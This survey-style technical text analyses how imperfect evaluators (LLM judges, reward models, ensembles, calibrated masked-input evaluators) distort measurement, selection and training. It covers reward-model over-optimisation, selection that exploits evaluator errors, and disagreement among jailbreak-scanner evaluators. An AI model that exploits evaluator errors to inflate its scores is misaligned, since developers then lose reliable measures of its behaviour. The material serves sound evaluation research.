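Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10 per cent, and the judge rejects 70 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. A model exactly at the limit would have 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 16 per cent of its answers rejected. Suppose also that the developer has 10,000 judged answers and estimates the judge's error rates from 500 labelled ones, 50 of them wrong. To keep the risk of certifying a model at the limit to about 5 per cent, the developer has to lower the threshold for the rejection rate to 13.6 per cent, which a model would meet with a true failure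 rate of 6.0 per cent. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true failure rate of 9.0 per cent would be low enough for certification.

Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the oracle gap. In this example the gap is so large that using the 500 human labels alone would work better, since they are enough to certify a model with an observed failure rate of up to 7.8 per cent. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge must be for its verdicts to help. Their test also has less power than versions of PPI, but they accept this because the test gives explicit error rates, which help a developer choose between judges.

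### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on every unbiased method for yes-or-no verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, adding the judge is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

For model A, ρ² is 0.20 and the factor is 1.25, so 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 250 labels alone. For model B the factor is 1.62. Even unlimited verdicts cannot raise these factors, because more verdicts do not reduce the uncertainty about the judge's bias.

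Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. This is because a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth whenever the model is right, yet gives the developer no information. If the model is 90 per cent accurate, a judge that catches every wrong answer but also rejects one right answer in nine agrees with the truth 90 per cent of the time, and it multiplies the value of the labels by 1.8.

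Even a useless judge can agree with the truth most of the time. Suppose a model is 95 per cent accurate and the judge accepts 95 per cent of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth 90.5 per cent of the time and its raw score has no bias, but ρ is zero and the judge does not reduce the number of labels needed.

High agreement with the true marks does not ensure a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge picks its own answer to each two-choice question and marks models by whether they give the same answer. A model that is right wherever the judge is right then loses a mark for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the ranking of such models is exactly reversed. Dorner and colleagues point out that an agreement rate of 99 per cent guarantees the right order only for models whose accuracies differ by more than two percentage points.

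In the paper's measurements on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below two except when the strongest judges marked a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to newer ones whenever the judge is no better at the task than the model it marks. The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can raise the factor to four, and one that makes a tenth as many can raise it to 20.

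PPI++ may not improve on using the labels alone when the calibration set is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but their proof concerns large samples, and PPI++ has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data with unlimited unlabelled cases, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100.

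The usual version of PPI++ also gives a narrower interval than labels alone, even when its actual error is larger. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, its intervals contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone. Mani and colleagues recommend choosing λ on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This removes the bias, but in the normal case it raises the correlation needed with 20 labels from 0.24 to 0.35.

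## Selecting the best candidate, and ensembles of evaluators

Best-of-n selection draws many candidates and keeps one, so it depends on individual scores, which the corrections in the previous section cannot fix. The evaluator is often a reward model, trained on human comparisons to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.

Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Over all candidates the errors average zero. But the highest of 1,000 scores will be about 4.6 above the mean, and half of this lead is error. The winner's true quality is therefore about 2.3 above the mean, while an exact evaluator would have found a candidate at 3.2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error. The share of the winner's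 lead that reflects true quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

This happens even if nobody is looking for the evaluator's mistakes, since a large positive error raises a candidate's rank just as much as high quality does. In this model, drawing more candidates still improves the quality of the one selected, but by less than its score rises. Drawing more can make the selected candidate worse if the errors vary more among bad candidates than among good ones.

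### Wrong answers among the accepted ones

The effect is easy to calculate for a judge that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f).

For a judge that accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, 10,000 candidates turn out as follows:

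| Candidates that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 98% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but on a hard problem so many of the answers are wrong that even the small fraction it mistakenly accepts outnumbers the correct answers.

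More candidates don't solve this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of a system that draws N candidates and submits a random one of those the judge accepts. If s is the share of candidates accepted, the chance that the submitted answer is right is

(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is a ceiling on the chance of success, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate. If 1 per cent of candidates are right, the chance of success is 7.7 per cent after ten candidates and levels off at 16.8 per cent by 100. But there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 candidates is right. Real selection methods show a similar gap. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated thousands of answers to each of 128 competition mathematics problems, at least one answer was right for 98 per cent of the problems, but a majority vote among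 the answers was right for only about 43 per cent.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the loss in terms of Youden's J. A system that submits the first accepted answer is wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s), which again gives 83 per cent in the example. They also find that as the selected answers are allowed to differ more from the model's usual output, the shortfall from the best achievable accuracy first grows, then may shrink if J is high enough, and finally stays constant.

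When people check every candidate the judge accepts, they lose time on the wrong ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this: experts must review 1 + (1 − p)f/(pt) candidates for each right one they find. In the 1 per cent row, that is about six. The judge's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 to 1 per cent to reduce it to two.

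### False positives and the number of attempts

A problem that yields its first accepted answer only after many attempts is probably a hard one, so that answer is more likely to be wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested this on mathematical problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, then had people and two language models recheck a sample of the accepted ones. The shares found wrong were:

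| Rechecked by | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DS-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

Both language models found the same trend as the people did, but at most about half as many errors. According to Rao and colleagues, many of the false positives are lucky guesses, where the final answer is correct but the reasoning is flawed.

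The increase is slower than their simplified theory implies. If the judge's false-positive rate were the same on every problem, and a problem that needed N attempts had a pass rate of exactly 1/N, the share of wrong answers would grow in proportion to N − 1. It would double from 28 per cent at two attempts to 56 per cent at three. The number of attempts is only a rough guide to difficulty, because an easy problem can take several attempts through bad luck.

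These errors also affect training. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Drawing 16 answers per problem instead of two tripled the number of pairs, but the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell slightly, from 21.7 to 20.7.

Stronger models can raise an evaluator's false-positive rate, because their wrong answers look more like right ones. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, treating the original tests as the evaluator and a more thorough set as the ground truth. The original tests passed 1.5 per cent of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. The correlation between the models' rankings by accuracy and by false-positive rate was 0.97.

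Reward models showed the same effect at a fixed threshold. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90 per cent of each model's right answers passed, this held for only nine of the 19. A developer who changes the generating model should therefore measure the evaluator's errors again. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to reset, so the developer has to improve the tests.

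### When to stop sampling

If a system picks its submission at random from the accepted answers, it can stop at the first acceptance, because further candidates cannot improve its chances. In Iyengar's simulations on programming contest problems, stopping early matched the success of drawing a fixed number of samples and used 5 to 25 per cent less of the budget.

Selection by highest score is more complicated, since more candidates can make the result worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat it as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a wider spread of scores. With few candidates the averages matter most, and selection helps. With many, the wider spread eventually produces a wrong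 answer that beats every right one. For normally distributed scores, this happens at roughly

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average one point higher than wrong answers' scores, the turning point is about 270,000 candidates when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2, about 260 when it is 1.3, and about 23 when it is 1.4.

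Yano and colleagues found this pattern in most of the six reward models they tested, with right answers having a higher mean score and wrong answers often having a wider spread. They turned the formula into a stopping rule that needs no labels. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores so far and treats the curve with the higher mean as the right answers. After at least 32 candidates, it stops if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. On datasets where extra candidates lowered accuracy, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n selection and used far fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on datasets where accuracy kept rising.

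The estimate is fragile, however. A standard deviation estimated from 32 scores is typically off by about an eighth, and in the example above a change of 0.1 moves the turning point more than tenfold. The rule also can't detect when an evaluator scores wrong answers higher on average, because it would treat those answers as the correct ones.

### When a small average error is enough

Developers usually know an evaluator's average error on a model's ordinary answers, but whether that limits the loss from selection depends on how far selection departs from those answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this dependence. Let ε² be the evaluator's mean squared error on ordinary answers, with quality measured from 0 to 1. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as before, since an answer must appear among the N draws to win. The mean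 squared error on selected answers is therefore at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N.

With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 candidates and 1 for 10,000, which gives no protection. An evaluator that is exact except that it overrates one answer in 10,000 by one point has ε = 0.01. A set of 10,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of including such an answer, which can then be selected.

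Drawing fewer candidates reduces this danger but makes it less likely that a good answer is among them. The coverage coefficient C measures how hard good answers are to find. It is the average, over the answers one would like to select, of

(how often the ideal selection gives this answer) / (how often the model gives it).

If the ideal is a right answer and the model is right 1 per cent of the time, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, if C is at least 16, every selection method has cases where the loss is at least a quarter of √(Cε²). They also give a method whose loss is never more than a constant times √(Cε²). A small average error therefore limits the loss only if ε² is much smaller than 1/C, which is the coverage condition. For C = 100, ε must be well below 0.1.

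The condition also explains why validation on random masks missed the error in the XOR example. An explanation method that uses two of 1,048,576 equally likely masks has a coverage coefficient of 524,288.

Best-of-n matches the optimal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the ratio above is bounded for every desirable answer and N is well chosen. If only the average ratio is bounded, the guaranteed bound on its loss is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), which is larger than the optimal rate when Cε² is below 1. The optimal method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. No answer's probability can grow by more than a fixed factor, however many candidates the system draws. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as N grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall.

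### Reward-model over-optimisation since 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall systematically in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this model. They then selected answers with a small model and scored them with the large one.

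For best-of-n, the true score followed the curve

d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d² is an estimate of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 candidates, for example, the whole gain would disappear at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

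Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The large model always gave the same verdict on the same pair, so the setup did not reproduce how people giving real feedback contradict themselves and one another.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, and that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why strong optimisation is so sensitive to error. When training maximises the average score minus a penalty of λ for each nat of KL divergence from the original model, the optimum multiplies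 each answer's probability by e^(score/λ), up to a common factor. An answer overrated by one point therefore becomes 7.4 times too likely relative to other answers when λ is 0.5, and about 22,000 times too likely when λ is 0.1.

They also calculated the highest score that any method could achieve at a given divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, though it needed almost 10,000 candidates at the largest divergences. Three common training methods scored well below it. For a given divergence, best-of-n is therefore very efficient at raising the evaluator's score, including the part of the score that is error.

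### Averaging several evaluators

A natural repair is to train several evaluators and combine their scores. Suppose there are m of them, their errors each have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

(mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²) / m² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/m).

| Correlation | 2 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators | Unlimited |
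|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 64% | 60% |

At a correlation of 0.6, ten evaluators leave 64 per cent of the variance, so the typical error falls by only a fifth.

The benefit of an ensemble depends on where its evaluators' errors come from. Finite-sample error depends on which cases were in the training data and on random choices during training, so it can differ between evaluators and partly cancel. Evaluators trained on the same data with different random seeds still share the errors due to that sample. Training each evaluator on a different part of the data makes their errors more independent, but each then learns from less data. For simple well-specified models, averaging ten evaluators, each trained on a tenth of the data, is no better than training one on all of it.

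Averaging doesn't cancel any of the error from misspecification when every evaluator has the same limitation. Suppose the chance of rain when the barometer is falling is either 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the wind. Ten models with no input for wind will all learn to predict 0.7, so their average will also be 0.7. Their perfect agreement could easily be mistaken for a sign of accuracy.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training against an ensemble. As the number m of independently drawn reward models grows, the outcome approaches that of training on their expected score, with a gap of order 1/√m. Over-optimisation therefore disappears as m grows if the expected score equals the true one, but adding models does not remove any bias in the expected score, and training still optimises that biased score.

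### Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares the average with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score from any member, so a single member that doesn't overrate an answer is enough to prevent a mistake. The other subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between members. The following invented scores from five evaluators show how the rules differ:

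| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Bad, overrated by one evaluator | 5, 5, 5, 5, 16 | 7.2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Excellent but unusual | 5, 9, 9, 10, 12 | 9.0 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 9.0 | 8 | 8.4 |

Averaging ranks a bad answer above the good one because of one evaluator's mistake. Both cautious rules prevent this, but taking the lowest score also ranks the excellent answer below the good one, because one evaluator underrated it. Both rules choose the answer that every evaluator overrated.

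The lowest score is also noisier than the average. With five independent, normally distributed errors of variance σ², its variance is 0.45σ², compared with 0.2σ² for the average. Using it helps only if the evaluators disagree more on the answers that the ensemble overrates.

Developers still use both cautious rules. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest score from models trained on different splits of the data. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of items, subtracts a disagreement penalty from the average score. The paper notes that this leaves any bias shared by all members. Its experiments compare whole scoring systems, so they don't show how much the penalty contributes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses the covariance between members' errors and reports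 a negative result for selecting by disagreement.

Another objection to ensembles is their cost. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that they are impractical because organisations typically train only one reward model per domain, and proposes a cautious form of best-of-n that works with a single reward model.

### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. For each task and model size, this gave 25 reward models with nearly identical accuracy on held-out data (a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points).

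Two reward models from different pretraining runs nevertheless disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time, both on summaries of Reddit posts and on assistant replies. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they gave too high a score to each other's top choices.

Ensembles of five therefore worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. On the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the original model's summary in the following share of cases:

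| Evaluator used for selection | Share preferred |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning runs, averaged | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining runs, averaged | 90% |

Averaging the evaluators' scores and the more cautious rules gave similar results. Averaging was usually the best rule or close to it, and using the lowest score was generally worse.

None of the ensembles stopped the reward models' shared mistakes from shaping the output. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, the share of its replies in list format rose to about 50 per cent, although the share was only 8 per cent among both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter, with fewer numbers, when the goal was factual accuracy. All the members rewarded these changes, so a disagreement penalty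 could not have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are very unlike the training data.

The larger reward model may have made the results look too good because it was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more over-optimisation in the trained models, though it too favoured the ensembles over single reward models.

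### Ensembles of masked-input evaluators

The same reasoning applies to EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. Suppose a mask shows only noise and the true probability of label 1 is 0.5. One copy of EVAL-X predicts 0.99, and another, trained from a different seed, predicts 0.01. Each prediction has a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the truth, but averaging the two gives exactly 0.5. More generally, for every mask, the KL divergence of the averaged prediction from the truth is at most the average of the individual copies' divergences.

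An explanation method that searches over masks can undo much of this benefit. In the XOR example with 20 inputs, 786,432 masks hide at least one of the two bits that matter and so carry no information about the label. Suppose ten evaluators each lean towards 1 or 0 at random on every such mask, independently of one another. All ten will still lean towards 1 on about 768 of these masks and towards 0 on about 768 others, and one mask of each kind is enough for a bad explanation. Scoring an explanation by the lowest probability that any member gives the label would be safer, because a single member that outputs 0.5 brings the score down to −0.69.

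Real evaluators are unlikely to be this independent. Copies of EVAL-X that differ only in their seeds share their training data, their architecture and the way they represent hidden inputs. They would all be extrapolating on single-pixel masks, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models shared errors when extrapolating. The film-review experiments of Hsia and colleagues also suggest shared errors, because words chosen with four copies of an evaluator scored well on other copies too. An ensemble should therefore help against overconfidence that varies with the seed. Training on the masks that the explanation method can produce would address errors on very short explanations more directly.

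### Language models that make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges. By the variance formula, such a panel is equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

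*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that pairs of more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not be more independent. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

When most judges make the same mistake, majority voting makes that mistake more certain. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, accepted 95.5 per cent of right answers, compared with 93.1 per cent for a single call. But it also accepted 53.4 per cent of wrong answers, up from 50.7 per cent.

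Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling on success on a given problem exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. This was true of 61 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, and overall success hardly changed. The judges' mistakes varied more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. There, voting cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

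Combining different kinds of evaluators also gave mixed results. Weaver, a method that merges the scores of many weak verifiers, selected a correct answer on 86 to 93 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 per cent for selection by judges. On GPQA, Weaver's rate was only about 43 per cent, below the 46 to 49 per cent from a single judge call. Developers therefore need a labelled sample of their task to know which method to use.

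Asking the evaluator an easier question can help more than repeating the same one. Nie and colleagues found that repeated votes from one judge soon stopped improving its ability to reject wrong solutions. They instead had a model search each part of a solution for possible errors and then judge each proposed error separately. They compared the two methods on a set of university competition problems, using the same model and allowing each method to reject at most 5 per cent of correct solutions. Voting rejected 38 per cent of wrong solutions, and their method rejected 70 per cent. Training the model that checks the proposed errors raised their method's rate to 90 per cent. They used weaker models to imitate a situation in which problems are too hard for the judge to solve.

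### Changing the evaluator

Even when nobody selects on the evaluator's score, a reported result can depend heavily on which evaluator produced it. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a program that sends attack prompts to a language model and reports how often the attacks succeed. They kept the prompts and the model's replies fixed and compared Garak's default evaluators, which mostly look for set words and patterns, with a language-model judge.

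The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half of replies, and in one of those on 97 per cent. Switching evaluators could raise or lower the reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points. Replacing the default evaluators in unreliable categories raised accuracy from 72 to 89 per cent, but the reference labels came from another language model, which the researchers checked against human labels.

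When two evaluators give different yes-or-no verdicts on the same reply, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. In the category with 97 per cent disagreement, one or both evaluators were wrong on at least 48.5 per cent of replies. Two evaluators can also be wrong about the same replies, so agreement puts no upper limit on their error rates. Finding these shared errors requires correct labels from another source.

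## Recalibrating the evaluator

Developers who have some correct labels can also use them to recalibrate the evaluator. They leave the evaluator itself unchanged and use a calibration set to fit a function to convert its outputs into calibrated probabilities. This can correct the score of a bad explanation, but only if they recalibrate each mask separately and on the right cases. Recalibrating on the wrong cases raises that score.

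### Temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

Suppose a judge gives 100 answers a 0.7 probability of being right, another 100 a probability of 0.8 and another 100 a probability of 0.9. People then mark all 300 answers. The three standard methods change the judge's probabilities as follows:

| Judge's output | Share right | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
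|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a number T and converts the result back into a probability. The developer picks the T that gives the best average log score on the calibration set, here about 4.4. A T above 1 moves every output towards 0.5. The method needs few labels because it fits only one number, but it cannot move an output from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a judge is right only 40 per cent of the time when it outputs 0.7, no T can correct that output. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant after multiplying the log-odds by a slope.

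Histogram binning sorts the outputs into bins and replaces each output with the share of right answers in its bin. In the example, it keeps the drop from 0.64 to 0.60, which may be due to chance. Isotonic regression fits the closest set of values that never decreases as the output rises, so it merges the last two groups into one with 124 right answers out of 200.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, point out that recalibrating an evaluator's scores with a strictly increasing function, such as temperature scaling, never changes how it ranks cases. A protocol that keeps the highest-scoring answer will therefore choose the same answer before and after recalibration.

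### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups cases into bins by the evaluator's output and averages the gap between the mean output and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. For the judge above, the ECE is (0.20 + 0.16 + 0.30)/3 = 0.22.

With little data, the ECE is too high. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities will differ from the observed frequencies, which vary by chance. If her forecasts are all close to 0.5, her ECE will average about 0.16 on 24 cases in four equal bins, and about 0.01 on 10,000 cases in ten. Wide bins can make the ECE too low, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. Afrin and Shihab therefore rely mainly on the log score and the Brier score, which need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference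 between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

### Recalibrating one mask at a time

The noise-reading evaluator from the XOR example shows that a low average error can hide large errors on individual masks. With 20 inputs, it outputs 0.99 when only noise A is visible and 0.01 when only noise B is visible. It is off by 0.49 on each of these two masks and exact on the other 1,048,574, so its ECE over random masks is 2 × 0.49/1,048,576, or about 0.0000009.

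Recalibrating over all masks at once makes the problem slightly worse. With ten bins, the top bin contains both the outputs of 0.99 and the cases where both bits are visible and the evaluator correctly outputs 1. The latter cases are 131,072 times as common, so the observed frequency in the bin is 0.999996, and histogram binning raises the 0.99 to that value.

The remedy is to apply the mask that shows only noise A to every case in the calibration set. The evaluator outputs 0.99 each time, but the label is 1 in only about half the cases, so histogram binning replaces 0.99 with about 0.5. After the same correction for noise B, the bad explanation gets the correct score, ln 0.5 = −0.69.

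This works for any mask that shows only noise, because the label is then 1 half the time whatever the evaluator outputs, and only an output of 0.5 is calibrated. On informative masks, a calibrated evaluator can still give the wrong probability for particular inputs. In the weather example, an evaluator that sees the barometer and the wind is calibrated if it outputs 0.7 whenever the barometer is falling, even though the true chance of rain is 0.5 when the wind is also easterly. An explanation method could show these two inputs only on easterly days with a falling barometer when a hidden radar image makes rain certain. On those days it would score ln 0.7 = −0.36, while an exact evaluator would give it −0.69.

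### The co-adaptation trap

Recalibrating a mask on the cases where the explanation method chose it, which are the cases the evaluator will score, can improve a bad explanation's score. The bad explanation shows noise A only when the label is 1, so the observed frequency in those cases is 100 per cent. Recalibration therefore raises 0.99 to 1, and the explanation gets a perfect score of 0. In the three-bit example, the same procedure changes a correct 0.7 to 0.9 and raises the encoding explanation's score from −0.44 to −0.33.

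The resulting evaluator has learned the code, much as the FRESH classifier does through retraining. It is perfectly calibrated on the cases it scores, while the exact evaluator, which outputs 0.5, looks badly miscalibrated on them. A developer who checks calibration on the explanation method's selections will therefore prefer the wrong evaluator. The calibration cases must use masks that are independent of the inputs and labels, as Puli and colleagues do when they train an evaluator.

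Jethani and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that train a selector and a predictor together, and call it co-adaptation. They prove that the best solution selects at most one input per case if the inputs determine the label, there are at least as many inputs as classes, and the method penalises each extra input selected. One input is enough because its position can identify the class.

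An experiment by Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, suggests that the selector need not even be trained to improve the predictor's accuracy. They trained a selector only to pick about 10 per cent of the words in beer reviews. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached about 58 per cent on the same snippets. However, the predictor trained on snippets did much worse on validation data, so overfitting explains part of the gap.

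Their remedy is to train an attacker to find snippets that make the predictor give the wrong label, then train the predictor to treat those snippets as uninformative. This method selected better snippets than recent competing methods.

### Multicalibration

Calibration on each mask is a special case of multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced to protect groups of people from unfair predictions. An evaluator is α-multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, in every group, the cases with output v have an average true probability within α of v. The groups can overlap, and a small fraction of each group is exempt. In the weather example, adding a group for easterly days would expose the error that calibration on the whole mask missed. The outcome indistinguishability that the debate protocol requires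 of Bob is a related condition.

The algorithm corrects one error at a time:

1. Start with any evaluator and round its outputs to a grid of values.
2. For each group and each output value, compare the output with the observed frequency.
3. If a large enough set of cases is off by more than α, shift its outputs to the observed frequency.
4. Repeat until no such set remains, because a correction in one group can upset another that overlaps with it.

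The process ends because every correction brings the evaluator closer to the truth. If a set contains a share w of all cases and the evaluator's output on that set is off by g, correcting the output lowers the average squared distance from the true probabilities by wg². That distance starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed is at most of order

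ln(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the share of cases in the smallest group. The number of groups matters little, but their size matters a great deal. If each case comes with one random mask out of 1,048,576, then γ is about one in a million. With α = 0.1, the denominator alone calls for about 340 trillion cases.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that when each group's error is weighted by its size, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ cases, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For ε = 0.01, that is about a million cases instead of 10,000. But a guarantee at ε = 0.01 does not rule out an error of 0.49 on a group that makes up one in a million cases, because the weighting reduces that error to less than 0.0000005.

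Applying every mask to the same labelled cases avoids the shortage of labels. By a standard bound, about 3,500 cases are enough to estimate one frequency for each of the million masks, with 95 per cent confidence that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. But this takes about 3.7 billion runs of the evaluator. At 1,000 runs a second, a single check would take six weeks, and with 30 inputs it would take more than 160 years. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is no general shortcut, because for some collections of groups the running time must grow as a power of the number of groups.

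A developer can instead check only the masks that the explanation method produces, but a method trained against the corrected evaluator may start producing masks that nobody has checked.

### Tests on explanation methods

Puli and colleagues briefly suggest, in one sentence on future work, that calibration is one way to reduce the harm from misestimation. Nobody appears to have tested this on EVAL-X or STRIPE-X scores. The closest experiments concern methods that rank inputs by hiding some of them and measuring how the model's output changes.

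Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show that when a fixed set of inputs is visible, the model's average log score falls short of the best score its outputs could support by exactly its calibration error, measured as a KL divergence. Calibrating on complete inputs doesn't reliably reduce this error. For one vision transformer image classifier, ordinary temperature scaling raised the largest error under masking from 0.262 to 0.306 nats. Their method, ReCalX, uses random masks to fit a separate temperature for each range of the fraction of inputs hidden, and it reduced the error to 0.008 nats.

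The recalibrated model's explanations were also better. On electricity price data, removing the three features it ranked highest and retraining raised the loss by 33 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the original model's top three. This test removes the same features from every case, so the mask cannot reveal the label, whereas it can in ROAR.

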